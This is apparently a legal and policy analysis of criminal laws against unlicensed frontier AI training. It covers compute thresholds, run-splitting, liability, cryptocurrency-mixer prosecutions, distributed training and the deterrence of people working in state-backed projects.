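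Developers plan the size of a run in advance because they have to pay for it. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second for an H100 chip, and an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the bill's 10^25 threshold works out as follows:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

6.9 million × $2 ≈ $14 million

Reaching this threshold costs $14 million in computing, which nobody spends by accident, so a law that uses it would not endanger hobbyists. It would, however, cover many companies well behind the leaders. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but only to presume that a model's developer should have extra safety duties.

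Because algorithms keep improving, Congress could let an agency lower the compute threshold, much as BIS revises its chip thresholds. The agency would have to publish each change before it took effect. The law would also need to cover runs that were legal when they started, perhaps by giving developers 30 days to stop or apply for a license.

A size limit would miss small models trained on dangerous data. For these, the law could impose a duty that begins only once the developer knows of the danger. The agency would publish tests and threshold scores, and a developer whose model exceeded a threshold would have to secure and report it. Ignoring that duty would be a crime, but training the model would not.

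### How to stop people splitting a run

A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, save it, and continue training later with another 6 × 10^24. Each run would be below the limit, but the finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Developers could also pass the model between companies or train several models and merge them.

The law should therefore count all the computing used to produce a model's weights, no matter who did it. The total should include the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Otherwise, a developer could shift much of the computing to another model and leave it out.

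An AI law could punish anyone who divides a training run to evade the limit, without proof that they knew dividing it was illegal. American law already treats cash transactions this way. Banks must report those above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report. In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court required proof that the accused knew that breaking up the transaction was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

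### Who should be liable?

The bill's ban on funding or possessing a forbidden system could affect far more people than those who run AI projects. A pension fund that owns shares in Google's parent company helps fund that company's AI research, and someone who downloads a free model possesses it. A narrower law could cover four groups.

- Directors and other managers should be liable if they order a run or let it continue, knowing its size and that it has no license.
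- Engineers should be liable only if they know the same two facts. Those who know about only part of the project would then be safe, and prosecutors could use them as witnesses.
- Funders should be liable if they provide money for the particular run. Buying shares in a company should not be enough.
- Cloud providers should have to ask for a license number before renting out enough chips to pass the limit. Willfully skipping this check could be a lesser offense, while a provider that knew the run was illegal would be guilty of the main crime.

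Some regulatory laws go further against managers. In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had got into food in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent the problem, not that he had taken part in it or known about it. He was fined $250. That approach can be fair for a small fine, but not for 20 years in prison. A fairer law for AI would require the chief executive to certify the company's largest training runs each year and would punish a knowingly false certificate.

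### Recklessness, attempts and conspiracy

The bill's recklessness standard is easier to defend than its critics suggest, because a crime that required intent would miss people who knowingly risk everyone's lives. The standard is harder to defend when combined with the precursor traits, such as the ability to hack computers or speed up AI research. Anyone who trains a model larger than all previous ones knows there is a real chance that it will have these abilities. If it does, prosecutors could argue that the developer was reckless to train it.

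If the crime is defined by a limit on the size of a training run, prosecutors rarely need a recklessness standard, because they can prove knowledge from the budget, the chip order and the training plan. The doctrine of conscious avoidance would cover a director who tells staff not to calculate the run's total size.

The law needs to criminalize attempts because a conviction after the model exists may come too late. On 2,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 operations would take nearly five months. Prosecutors could step in during the first week if they had a training plan for 3 × 10^25 operations and proof that the run had begun. Buying chips alone should not count as an attempt, because the buyer may still intend to apply for a license.

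The September 3 summary proposes punishing anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban. The word "circumvent" is risky because it could cover a company that deliberately trains a model just below the limit. Tax law allows people to arrange their affairs to stay below a threshold if they do not lie about it, and an AI law should too.

A conspiracy charge can apply before any training begins. Prosecutors would have to show that at least two people agreed to carry out the illegal run. The law should also require a concrete step towards it, because a discussion at a conference might otherwise be mistaken for a conspiracy.

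### Protection for people who report

Federal courts generally do not excuse someone who abandons an attempt after taking a substantial step. For AI training, that rule would remove a reason to stop. An engineer who has worked on an illegal run for a month should be able to avoid punishment by reporting it before the model passes the limit. Once the model has passed the limit, the first person to report could receive immunity, as the first cartel member to confess can under American antitrust policy. The person who ordered the run should not qualify, because they could otherwise start it, take the profit and then report everyone else.

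The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill (SB 3444), would offer a different kind of protection. A developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This encourages openness, but it protects developers for publishing documents rather than for revealing a violation. A criminal law should give credit for information that lets the authorities stop a training run.

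### Penalties

A single maximum of 20 years would put a junior engineer in the same sentencing range as the executive who ordered the training run. A law could set 10 years as the ordinary maximum and reserve 20 for people who gave the order and deceived inspectors.

Since an unlicensed developer may have no gain to double, the court could base the fine on the market price of the computing used. At five times that price, the fine for the $14 million run above would be $70 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. The court could also confiscate the chips and order the weights deleted.

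Dissolving a company is a poor routine penalty. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002 for obstructing an investigation into the energy company Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then thousands of employees who had nothing to do with the case had lost their jobs. A government would also hesitate to dissolve a company that runs hospitals' computer systems, and executives would know it. Revoking the company's license to train large models would be a more credible threat.

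### Vagueness and free speech

The Constitution does not allow a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or that police and prosecutors can apply it as they please. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that imposed longer sentences on people with past convictions for certain crimes. That part covered any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury", a phrase judges had tried and failed for years to apply consistently.

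The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is at least as uncertain, because nobody has built a superintelligence and researchers disagree about how to build one. The bill's list of six traits helps only if prosecutors cannot add others. Requiring that the accused knew the relevant facts also helps, as does letting people ask the regulator in advance. In 1982, the Supreme Court gave both as reasons to tolerate some vagueness in a business regulation.

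A limit on operations would probably survive a free speech challenge. Courts have held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, which matters most to people who publish open software. But the limit would apply to running a large cluster, regardless of the model's output or its developer's beliefs. Under United States v. O'Brien (1968), the government may regulate conduct that includes some expression if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary. Preventing a catastrophe is clearly important. The developer's best argument would be that the number is arbitrary, so Congress would need to explain its choice.

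MIRI's research restrictions would be much more vulnerable if they stopped scientists from publishing ideas. In 1979, a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar information. A ban on papers about efficient training would affect far more people and be just as hard to maintain once someone abroad had published the method.

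### A model offense and three cases

A short version of the offense could read:

1. Nobody may train an AI model past 10^25 operations without a license.
2. The total includes all earlier training of the same weights, the training of any models merged into it, and the computing used to generate its training data.
3. It is a crime to order, carry out or continue such training, or to supply money or computing power for it, knowing that the model will pass the limit and that the training has no license. It is also a crime to divide a run between people or companies to hide its size.
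4. Attempt and conspiracy are crimes. People who report the run before the model passes the limit are not guilty, unless they ordered it.
5. Anyone in charge of a model of any size who learns that it has exceeded a danger score on an official test must secure it and report it within 72 hours. Knowingly failing to do so is a lesser crime.
6. Publishing research is not a crime under this law.

Lena runs a start-up that downloads a free model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and trains it further with 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so she needs a license. She is guilty if she read the publisher's figure and went ahead without a license, but not if the publisher never gave a figure and she honestly thought the model was smaller. Congress might decide to ignore small additions to other people's models. European guidance, for instance, treats a company that modifies a model as its new provider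 only if the extra computing is more than a third of the original. Lena's addition is 37.5 percent of the original, so she would still need a license under that rule.

Victor owns two laboratories. One trains a model with 7 × 10^24 operations and sells it to the other, which trains it further with the same amount. Victor wrote to both directors, "Keep each half under the limit." The total, 1.4 × 10^25, exceeds the limit, so Victor and any director who understood the plan are guilty. Omar, an engineer at the second laboratory, was told that the first had used only 7 × 10^23 operations. That would have made the total 7.7 × 10^24, which is legal, so he is not guilty. Hana, a manager at the cloud company, noticed Victor's signature on both contracts, strongly suspected the plan, and told a colleague not to ask for a license number. A jury could treat this as knowledge of the plan.

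Daniel, a university biologist, trains a model on virus data with 5 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the limit. An official test shows that it gives dangerous help with making a pathogen more deadly. If Daniel locks the model away and reports the result the next day, he has committed no crime. If he hides the result and posts the weights online, he is guilty only of the lesser offense, although he may have done more damage than Victor. If he never runs the test, he may have broken no rule. Congress could close that gap by requiring tests for every biology model above a much lower size, but many university laboratories would then have to test harmless models.

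## Can software authors be held responsible for what others do with their code?

Courts can hold software authors responsible, but so far have done so only when the authors did more than publish code. The closest cases concern cryptocurrency mixers, programs that hide where money came from. American prosecutors won convictions by showing that the defendants ran a service and knew criminals used it. Dutch judges went further and treated the design of the software as part of the crime.

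These cases matter because a ban on frontier AI training is easiest to enforce against an operator, such as a company or ministry, but some AI projects may not have one. Volunteers can train a model together over the internet, and a developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to run or train further.

### How volunteers train a model together

Developers usually train large models in one place because the chips exchange huge amounts of data after every step. Newer methods need far less communication. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant trained a copy of the model on its own share of the text for 30 steps. The participant then calculated how its copy had changed, compressed the result more than 146-fold and uploaded it. Every participant applied the average of the selected changes before the next round.

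The finished model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues called the run the largest of its kind in March 2026, and nobody appears to have announced a larger one since. By the usual rule of thumb, it took:

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty and a twentieth of the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The organizers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so the participants were not hobbyists. If a B200 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 80 participants with eight chips each would need six months to reach 10^25.

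Home computers are much slower. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that the company Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The training took 40 days and used 500 billion tokens and about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At that pace, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take more than 40 years.

Agora's design could still complicate a prosecution. It divides the model into seven stages, and each contributor's machine holds only one, so no contributor has a complete copy. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes how to run the finished model this way too, without anyone assembling the full set of weights.

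Both runs nevertheless had people in charge. Covenant's developers prepared the data and changed the training settings during the run when participation fell and again when progress stalled. A program called a validator scored the contributions and selected which to use. In Agora, a single gatekeeper program admitted every machine and assigned it a stage, while Pluralis hosted the services that saved copies of the run. About 15 machines left each day, so admitting no new machines would probably have ended the run within weeks.

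### The mixer cases

Anyone can follow a payment in Bitcoin or Ethereum on a public ledger. A mixer breaks the trail by pooling many people's money. Tornado Cash did this with smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. A user deposited a fixed amount, received a secret code and later used it to withdraw the same amount to a new address. The developers never held the money, and from May 2020 they could not change or stop the contracts that did.

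| Defendant | Charges | Verdict | Sentence and later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Storm (Tornado Cash) | Conspiracies to launder money, break sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business | New York, August 2025: guilty of the last; jury deadlocked on the others | Up to five years; in March 2026 prosecutors sought a retrial on the other two counts |
| Alexey Pertsev (Tornado Cash) | Money laundering | Den Bosch, May 2024: guilty | 64 months; released with an electronic tag in February 2025 to prepare an appeal |
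| Keonne Rodriguez (Samourai Wallet) | Conspiracies to launder money and run an unlicensed money transmitting business | New York, July 2025: pleaded guilty to the second | Five years and a $250,000 fine |
| William Lonergan Hill (Samourai Wallet) | Same as Rodriguez | Same as Rodriguez | Four years and a $250,000 fine |

Storm was convicted under the federal law on unlicensed money transmitting. Despite its name, the law covers both businesses that fail to register and any business that moves money its operator knows to be the proceeds of crime. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the claim about failing to register and argued that Storm knew the money came from crime.

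Storm's lawyers argued that he could not have transmitted money he never controlled. Judge Katherine Polk Failla had rejected that argument in 2024, when she ruled that the statute does not require control of the funds. Prosecutors showed the jury that Storm and his partners ran the website through which most people used Tornado Cash, and that they kept running it after learning that North Korean hackers were laundering stolen money there. They also said Storm made about $12 million selling the project's tokens.

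The count the jurors agreed on required proof that Storm knew the money came from crime, while the other two required proof that he had joined a plan to launder it or to break sanctions. Jurors do not give reasons, but some may have accepted that he knew about the hackers without accepting that he was working with them.

A Dutch court found that Tornado Cash worked exactly as Pertsev and his partners had designed it, automatically hiding the origin of money with almost no barrier to abuse. Pertsev said he could not stop criminals from using it. The court answered that its makers had chosen to build something they could not stop, and that Pertsev had knowingly accepted a considerable chance that criminals would use it. On this reasoning, giving up control of software can count against its developer.

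The Samourai case raised fewer hard questions. The Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill*, says the two founders "developed, marketed, and operated" the mixer, and their marketing was the most damaging evidence against them. According to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025), Hill recommended Samourai on a darknet forum to someone who wanted to "clean dirty BTC". Rodriguez described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin" in a message and publicly encouraged hackers to send their proceeds to Samourai. The founders forfeited the roughly $6.4 million in fees that Samourai had earned.

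The government's case had a weakness, though. In 2023, staff at FinCEN, the Treasury office that regulates money transmitters, told prosecutors that Samourai probably did not count as one under the office's guidance, because it never took custody of users' money. The defense learned of this only in 2025. Both men pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed that opinion against the messages.

### Nobody owns an unstoppable program

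The Treasury had also tried to act against the software itself. In August 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use its smart contracts. Six users sued, and in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury (2024) the Fifth Circuit ruled for them.

The emergency powers act, IEEPA, lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others from using it. Nobody could keep others from using the unchangeable contracts. A procedure involving more than 1,000 volunteers had permanently removed the developers' control, and the contracts kept working for anyone in the world despite the sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

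Van Loon interpreted one word in one statute, though it is sometimes read as a ruling that code is beyond the law. It did not cover smart contracts that someone can still change, or decide whether the people who launched the unchangeable ones had committed a crime. A New York jury convicted Storm the following August.

### Is source code speech?

Developers' best-known legal victories came from disputes over encryption, which American law once treated as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a Colorado programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. It soon spread abroad through the internet, and federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had exported munitions without a license. During the investigation, MIT Press published the source code as a book, which was much harder to classify as a munition. The government closed the case in January 1996 without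 charging Zimmermann or giving a reason.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms export license, so he sued. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999 and struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

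The Ninth Circuit withdrew its 1999 decision to rehear the case with more judges, so the decision is not settled law, although people often cite it that way. The government then relaxed the rules, and the rehearing never took place. The Sixth Circuit did hold in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) is less famous but more useful to prosecutors. It concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind the New York court that tried Storm, agreed that code is speech. But it upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting the program, or even linking to copies, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Failla took a similar view of Tornado Cash.

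### The developers' defense and the prosecutors' answer

Storm's supporters argue that toolmakers should not be held responsible for what strangers do with their tools. Many people used Tornado Cash lawfully, including Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, who said he had used it to donate to Ukraine without exposing the recipients. The makers of encrypted messaging apps all know that some of their users are criminals, so they have reason to worry if that knowledge is enough for a conviction.

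Prosecutors answer that they charged a business, and that the code was only part of it. Storm could have shut down the website or screened its users properly without changing the contracts. This argument is persuasive in Storm's case and more so in Samourai's. It is less persuasive in Pertsev's, because the Dutch court's reasoning could apply to a developer who published the same contracts and then had no further involvement.

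The Justice Department has since moved closer to the developers' position. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for what their users did, or for unwitting breaches of regulations. In August, two weeks after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that the department would not approve new charges like Storm's where the software was truly decentralized and no third party had custody and control of users' assets. These statements do not bind the courts, and a later administration can withdraw them. Prosecutors still sought to retry Storm after the statements were made.

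A statute would be more durable. The CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency markets bill that the House passed in July 2025, would stop the government from treating developers as money transmitters if they do not control users' funds. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee objected to similar language in a Senate draft, saying it would weaken a law prosecutors need. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) described the bill as still pending in mid-November. An earlier article, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (Daodu, 2026), said the bill expires on January 3, 2027 if Congress has not passed it. Even if the bill passes, this protection concerns money transmission and would not help developers of AI training software.

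### What does not carry over to AI

The American mixer convictions depend on a law about moving money, and AI has no equivalent. Congress has long required money transmitters to register and has made it a crime for them to move funds they know are tied to crime. No American law requires anyone to register or get a license to coordinate a training run, even one as large as Covenant's. Legislators would first have to create such a duty, with an offense like the one in the previous section.

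Another difference is that money reaching a mixer may already be the proceeds of a theft or a drug sale, and the operator becomes guilty by knowing this. The computing power used in a training run has no such criminal origin, so prosecutors would have to show that the defendant knew the run would become a prohibited one.

AI cases are in one respect easier to prosecute than cases about cryptocurrency mixers. A mixer has thousands of users with separate purposes, so its author can point to the honest ones. But every contribution to a training run helps train the same model, so if the run is illegal, its coordinator cannot say that most participants were using it for something else.

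### Four roles in a banned run

Suppose a law forbids training past 10^25 operations without a license, and a group announces an unlicensed distributed run of 3 × 10^25.

The author of the training software has the strongest defense. American law would not punish someone who published a general tool two years earlier and learns from the news that the group is using it, because an accomplice must intend to assist the crime. Two Supreme Court cases suggest where the line is. In United States v. Falcone (1940), the Court held that people who supplied sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined the distillers' conspiracy, because nothing showed that they knew of it. In Direct Sales Co. v. United States (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had encouraged a country doctor to place large morphine orders and kept selling him far more than any honest practice could use.

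Training software is closer to sugar, an ordinary good, than to morphine, a restricted one, which favors its author. The author would lose this advantage by fixing bugs for the group after reading its announcement, or by adding a feature that hides a run's total size from inspectors. A court that followed the Dutch reasoning might also ask why the author had designed the software so that nobody could stop a run. Asking every author that question would be dangerous, because designing software to keep working when machines fail is also good engineering. In Agora, the same tolerance for departing machines makes training over home connections possible.

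The coordinator is the easiest person to convict, because someone has to choose the model's size and the amount of text, which together determine the total computation. Covenant's developers also adjusted the run while it was under way, which is the kind of continuing control that prosecutors looked for in the mixer cases. A coordinator might try to avoid liability by handing the validator's job to an unchangeable smart contract. Under Van Loon, the government might then be unable to block the contract as property, but the coordinator would still have launched the run knowing its size.

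The liability of someone who contributes computing power depends almost entirely on what they knew. A person whose graphics card processes one stage out of seven cannot tell from that work how large the whole run is. But Agora had a public dashboard, and a group that wants volunteers has to advertise. If the sign-up page gives the planned size and says that the run has no license, everyone who signs up there has been told. Payment would strengthen the case but is not essential. Covenant rewarded participants for useful work, and a contributor who collects such rewards every day for months would find it hard to claim that they had ignored the project.

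Prosecutors would still have to choose among hundreds of people in many countries. They could reasonably begin with contributors on Covenant's scale, who each supply a server's worth of expensive chips, and leave the owner of one gaming computer alone. That owner might provide a few thousandths of the total, and a prison sentence for it would be hard to defend.

Someone who hosts a model's weights becomes involved only after the model is trained, so an offense limited to training may not cover them. A legislature could add a crime of knowingly distributing an illegally trained model. A website that stores millions of models cannot check how each was made, so liability should begin when the authorities notify the site about a file and the site refuses to remove it. A person who responds to that notice by posting new copies elsewhere cannot claim that they had no way of knowing the model was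 illegally trained.

Hosts would rely on the encryption cases, since publishing a file resembles what Bernstein wanted to do much more than running a mixer does. No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. The argument that they are is weaker than it was for source code, which the judges protected because programmers can read it and learn from it. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way, although researchers publish them so that others can study and test the model. Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, *Corley* would let the government argue that it was restricting what the model can do. The government would then need evidence that this particular model was dangerous, which it would not need when prosecuting the training offense.

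## Does the threat of prosecution deter people inside state-backed projects?

The threat of prosecution probably deters foreign staff and some brokers, because they have homes, money or travel plans within a prosecutor's reach. It does little to deter engineers who stay in their own country and work for a government that wants the project. Nobody appears to have measured the effect directly, so the evidence comes from ordinary crime and related cases involving chips and weapons.

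### The basic sum

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people weigh the gain from a crime against the expected punishment. In a state-backed project, refusing can also be costly. The threat therefore deters someone when:

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from taking part + cost of refusing

The chance of punishment is the product of the chances of each step leading to it. *Deterrence*, a review by Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes these steps, which include arrest and conviction after an arrest. For a suspect abroad, arrest is usually the least likely step.

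Suppose, with invented figures, that a broker in Malaysia can earn $500,000 by supplying chips to a banned project and loses nothing by refusing. Prosecutors have a 30 percent chance of identifying and charging the broker, a 50 percent chance of then making an arrest, and an 80 percent chance of then winning a prison sentence. If the broker counts each year in prison as a $200,000 loss, a five-year sentence costs $1 million. Lost business and seized assets cost another $1.5 million.

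chance of punishment = 30% × 50% × 80% = 12%

expected cost = 12% × $2.5 million = $300,000

The broker takes the job. Doubling the sentence to ten years raises the expected cost to $420,000, which is still too low to deter the broker. Doubling the chance of identification instead raises it to $600,000, enough that the broker should refuse.

Suppose an engineer works in a state laboratory and never leaves the country. The project pays $100,000 more than other work, and refusing it would do $500,000 of damage to the engineer's career. There is a 20 percent chance that foreign prosecutors will charge the engineer, but only a 1 percent chance of an arrest if they do. A 20-year sentence and other losses would cost the engineer $5 million.

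chance of punishment = 20% × 1% × 80% = 0.16%

expected cost = 0.16% × $5 million = $8,000

gain + cost of refusing = $600,000

A court would have to impose a prison term of nearly 1,900 years to close that gap with longer sentences alone. Even without an arrest, an indictment harms the engineer by making foreign travel dangerous. If the engineer values foreign travel at $300,000, a 20 percent chance of losing it has an expected cost of $60,000. That is more than seven times the expected cost of prison, but only a tenth of what it would take to change the engineer's decision.

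Comparing the personal consequences of taking part and of refusing leaves out loyalty and belief. An engineer who thinks the model will cure diseases, or that a rival country is building the same thing, would see refusal as a loss even if it had no personal consequences.

### Certainty matters more than severity

In the simplest deterrence model, a 10 percent chance of ten years in prison deters as well as a 20 percent chance of five. Durlauf and Nagin formally analyze which mix of probability and sentence length a government should choose when the product of the two is held constant. Studies of actual offenders suggest that a higher chance of a shorter sentence usually deters better.

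Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. The largest effect was in an experiment on people who had not paid court fines. Those who faced an imminent and nearly certain jail term were much more likely to pay, even though the term was short. In California, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of a comparable group who did not face the longer sentence.

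The other three studies found no clear effect. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, did not visibly reduce those crimes. Young people in Florida did not commit noticeably fewer crimes on turning 18, when they became liable to adult punishment. In a national survey, young men knew that their risk of jail had risen at that age, but their reported behavior hardly changed. Nagin concludes that making an already long sentence longer deters few additional people, and perhaps none.

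Tyler's 2024 review in *Perceptual Deterrence* ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of Nagin's work, describes the certainty of being caught as "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. If that holds for AI crimes, hiring more investigators would deter more people than raising a maximum sentence from 10 years to 20.

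Nagin's explanation is that an arrest has informal consequences, such as shame and the loss of a career, whatever the sentence, and these may be worse than the legal penalty. Inside a state project, the informal consequences can be favorable instead. After Mehmet Hakan Atilla, the Halkbank manager, had served his American sentence, Turkey made him head of the Istanbul stock exchange. Khan remained a hero to many Pakistanis. An indictment may even be a reward for a scientist whose colleagues and neighbors admire people on a foreign wanted list.

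None of these studies covers officials or weapons scientists. Well-paid engineers may plan further ahead than teenage car thieves and so respond more to distant penalties, but they are also better able to see that nobody will arrest them.

### Who has something to lose

The people who contribute to a state project differ greatly in how much a foreign prosecutor can take from them.

| Group | What a foreign prosecutor can reach | Cost of refusing | Likely effect of the threat |
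|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers and brokers | Bank accounts, companies, business trips | Usually none | Substantial if detection is likely |
| Foreign nationals employed in the project | Assets, family ties and future at home | Usually a job | Strong |
| Home nationals who travel or publish | Conferences, foreign posts, research partners | Career, perhaps more | Moderate |
| Home nationals fully inside | Almost nothing | Career, perhaps freedom | Very small |

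People can also move between these groups. A researcher who attends conferences may stop traveling and publishing after a colleague is first arrested. That reduces the researcher's contact with outsiders but also makes the project harder to monitor.

### Americans in Chinese chip plants

The best test of whether the threat of prosecution deters foreign employees began on October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department barred "U.S. persons", including citizens and permanent residents living abroad, from supporting the development or production of advanced chips at plants in China without a license. According to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), the bar applies even if no American goods are involved, and earlier limits of this kind covered only work on weapons of mass destruction. A lawyer quoted by Sixth Tone said the rule put chip engineers in the same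 position as people helping nuclear, biological or missile programs.

Employers reacted within days. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reports that three American equipment makers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, began or prepared to withdraw staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese chipmaker. Mezha.Media reports that the Dutch company ASML and the Chinese toolmaker Naura suspended their American employees.

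No reliable count exists of how many people left for good. Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, thought the rule could affect hundreds of executives. The Wall Street Journal identified at least 43 American executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, according to Mezha.Media. In Semiconductor Digest, the research firm IDTechEx described "mass withdrawals" but gave no number. TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* later reported that the rule would affect fewer people than first feared.

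The fast withdrawals are good evidence that the rule changed behavior, since no other event that week explains them. But companies ordered most of them, and the same package of rules restricted the equipment their engineers were there to service, so the withdrawals don't show how many individuals would have left out of fear of prison. Some American specialists had also already left China because of its COVID restrictions, according to RSIS (2022), a Singapore research school, so the total number of departures would overstate the rule's effect.

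Three American researchers at Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai toolmaker, gave up core technical roles in August 2023, according to Zhang (2025), and two others followed. Shen reported in *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* that the last two cited "personal reasons" and stayed with the company. Changing jobs within the company may have satisfied the law while keeping much of their knowledge available to colleagues.

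AMEC's 2022 annual report listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as an American citizen, but by January 2026 Yin had renounced US citizenship and regained Chinese nationality, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). The filing does not give the rule as the reason, but the rule gave Yin an obvious one. For the founder of a large company, leaving it would probably have been a far greater loss than giving up US citizenship.

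An AI agreement could copy this rule with little effort by having each member forbid its own citizens to work on prohibited training anywhere in the world. Many of the foreigners in a banned project would probably leave quickly, and the state would have to rely on its own people and the few foreigners willing to change nationality.

### Korean and Taiwanese engineers

South Korea has prosecuted engineers for taking secrets to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. Prosecutors say a 2016 plan called Project Hefei set out for CXMT to obtain Samsung's 620-step manufacturing recipe by September and recruit key Samsung engineers by October. The head of development who led the plan had previously run DRAM development at Samsung, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap*.

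One former Samsung engineer received seven years in prison (CNews (2026), in *Дерзкий китайский новичок, покоривший мировой рынок DRAM, использовал украденные у Samsung технологии*). In September 2026 a former Samsung manager, probably the same person, admitted for the first time in an appeal court that CXMT's process was Samsung's (채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*). In a separate case, the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former employee of the chipmaker SK Hynix who had leaked image sensor secrets while looking for work with Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit (Wang (2026), in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*).

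The prosecutions did not stop CXMT, which now has about 10 percent of the world DRAM market. Its shares rose 470 percent on their first day of trading in Shanghai in July 2026 (Nam, *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?*, 2026). Chinese chip companies were still aggressively recruiting foreign engineers that November, according to Edaily's *삼성 엔지니어 사냥 나선 中…파격지원에 업계 '비상'* (2026).

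Nobody knows how many engineers turned down an offer, so continued recruitment does not prove that the threat of prosecution failed. The generous terms that Edaily describes might partly compensate recruits for the risk of prison, in which case the law has made them more expensive to hire. The terms might equally reflect a shortage of skilled people. Punishment was also slow, since the alleged plan dates from 2016 and the appeal was still going on ten years later.

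On September 13, 2026, South Korea's espionage offenses went from covering only acts involving North Korea to covering spying for any foreign country (AsiaOne's *South Korea's expanded espionage law takes effect* (2026)). It is too early to see any effect on recruitment.

Taiwan has punished leaks faster. A former engineer at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, joined the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier. He then asked former colleagues to open confidential files on their laptops so he could photograph them. His ten-year sentence became final on July 30, 2026, about a year after the case became public. According to the Hong Kong news agency report *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (香港中通社, 2026), three other engineers received sentences of six, three and two years.

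The buyer in that case was not Chinese, but another former TSMC employee allegedly planned to use secrets in China. Prosecutors say the employee, a deputy manager, copied 21 documents and worked with a Hong Kong partner to set up a materials analysis company there. They are seeking a seven-year sentence. TSMC itself discovered the copying and recovered all the documents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026). *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) reports four defendants in this case, not one.

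Taiwan and Korea can prosecute these engineers because they still live there or have reason to return. Their laws are less effective against someone who has moved to China permanently, and against knowledge carried in memory rather than in copied files. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT first tried to make the chips from what its recruits remembered, but it also wanted the written recipe, presumably because 620 steps are hard to remember exactly. An AI researcher may need fewer documents. Knowing which training methods failed at a leading laboratory could save a rival months, and the researcher can carry that knowledge across a border without copying anything.

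### Soviet scientists under a treaty ban

The Soviet biological weapons program is the clearest example of people working fully inside a state-backed project. The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and joined it in 1975, while it was expanding a secret program that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked at Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

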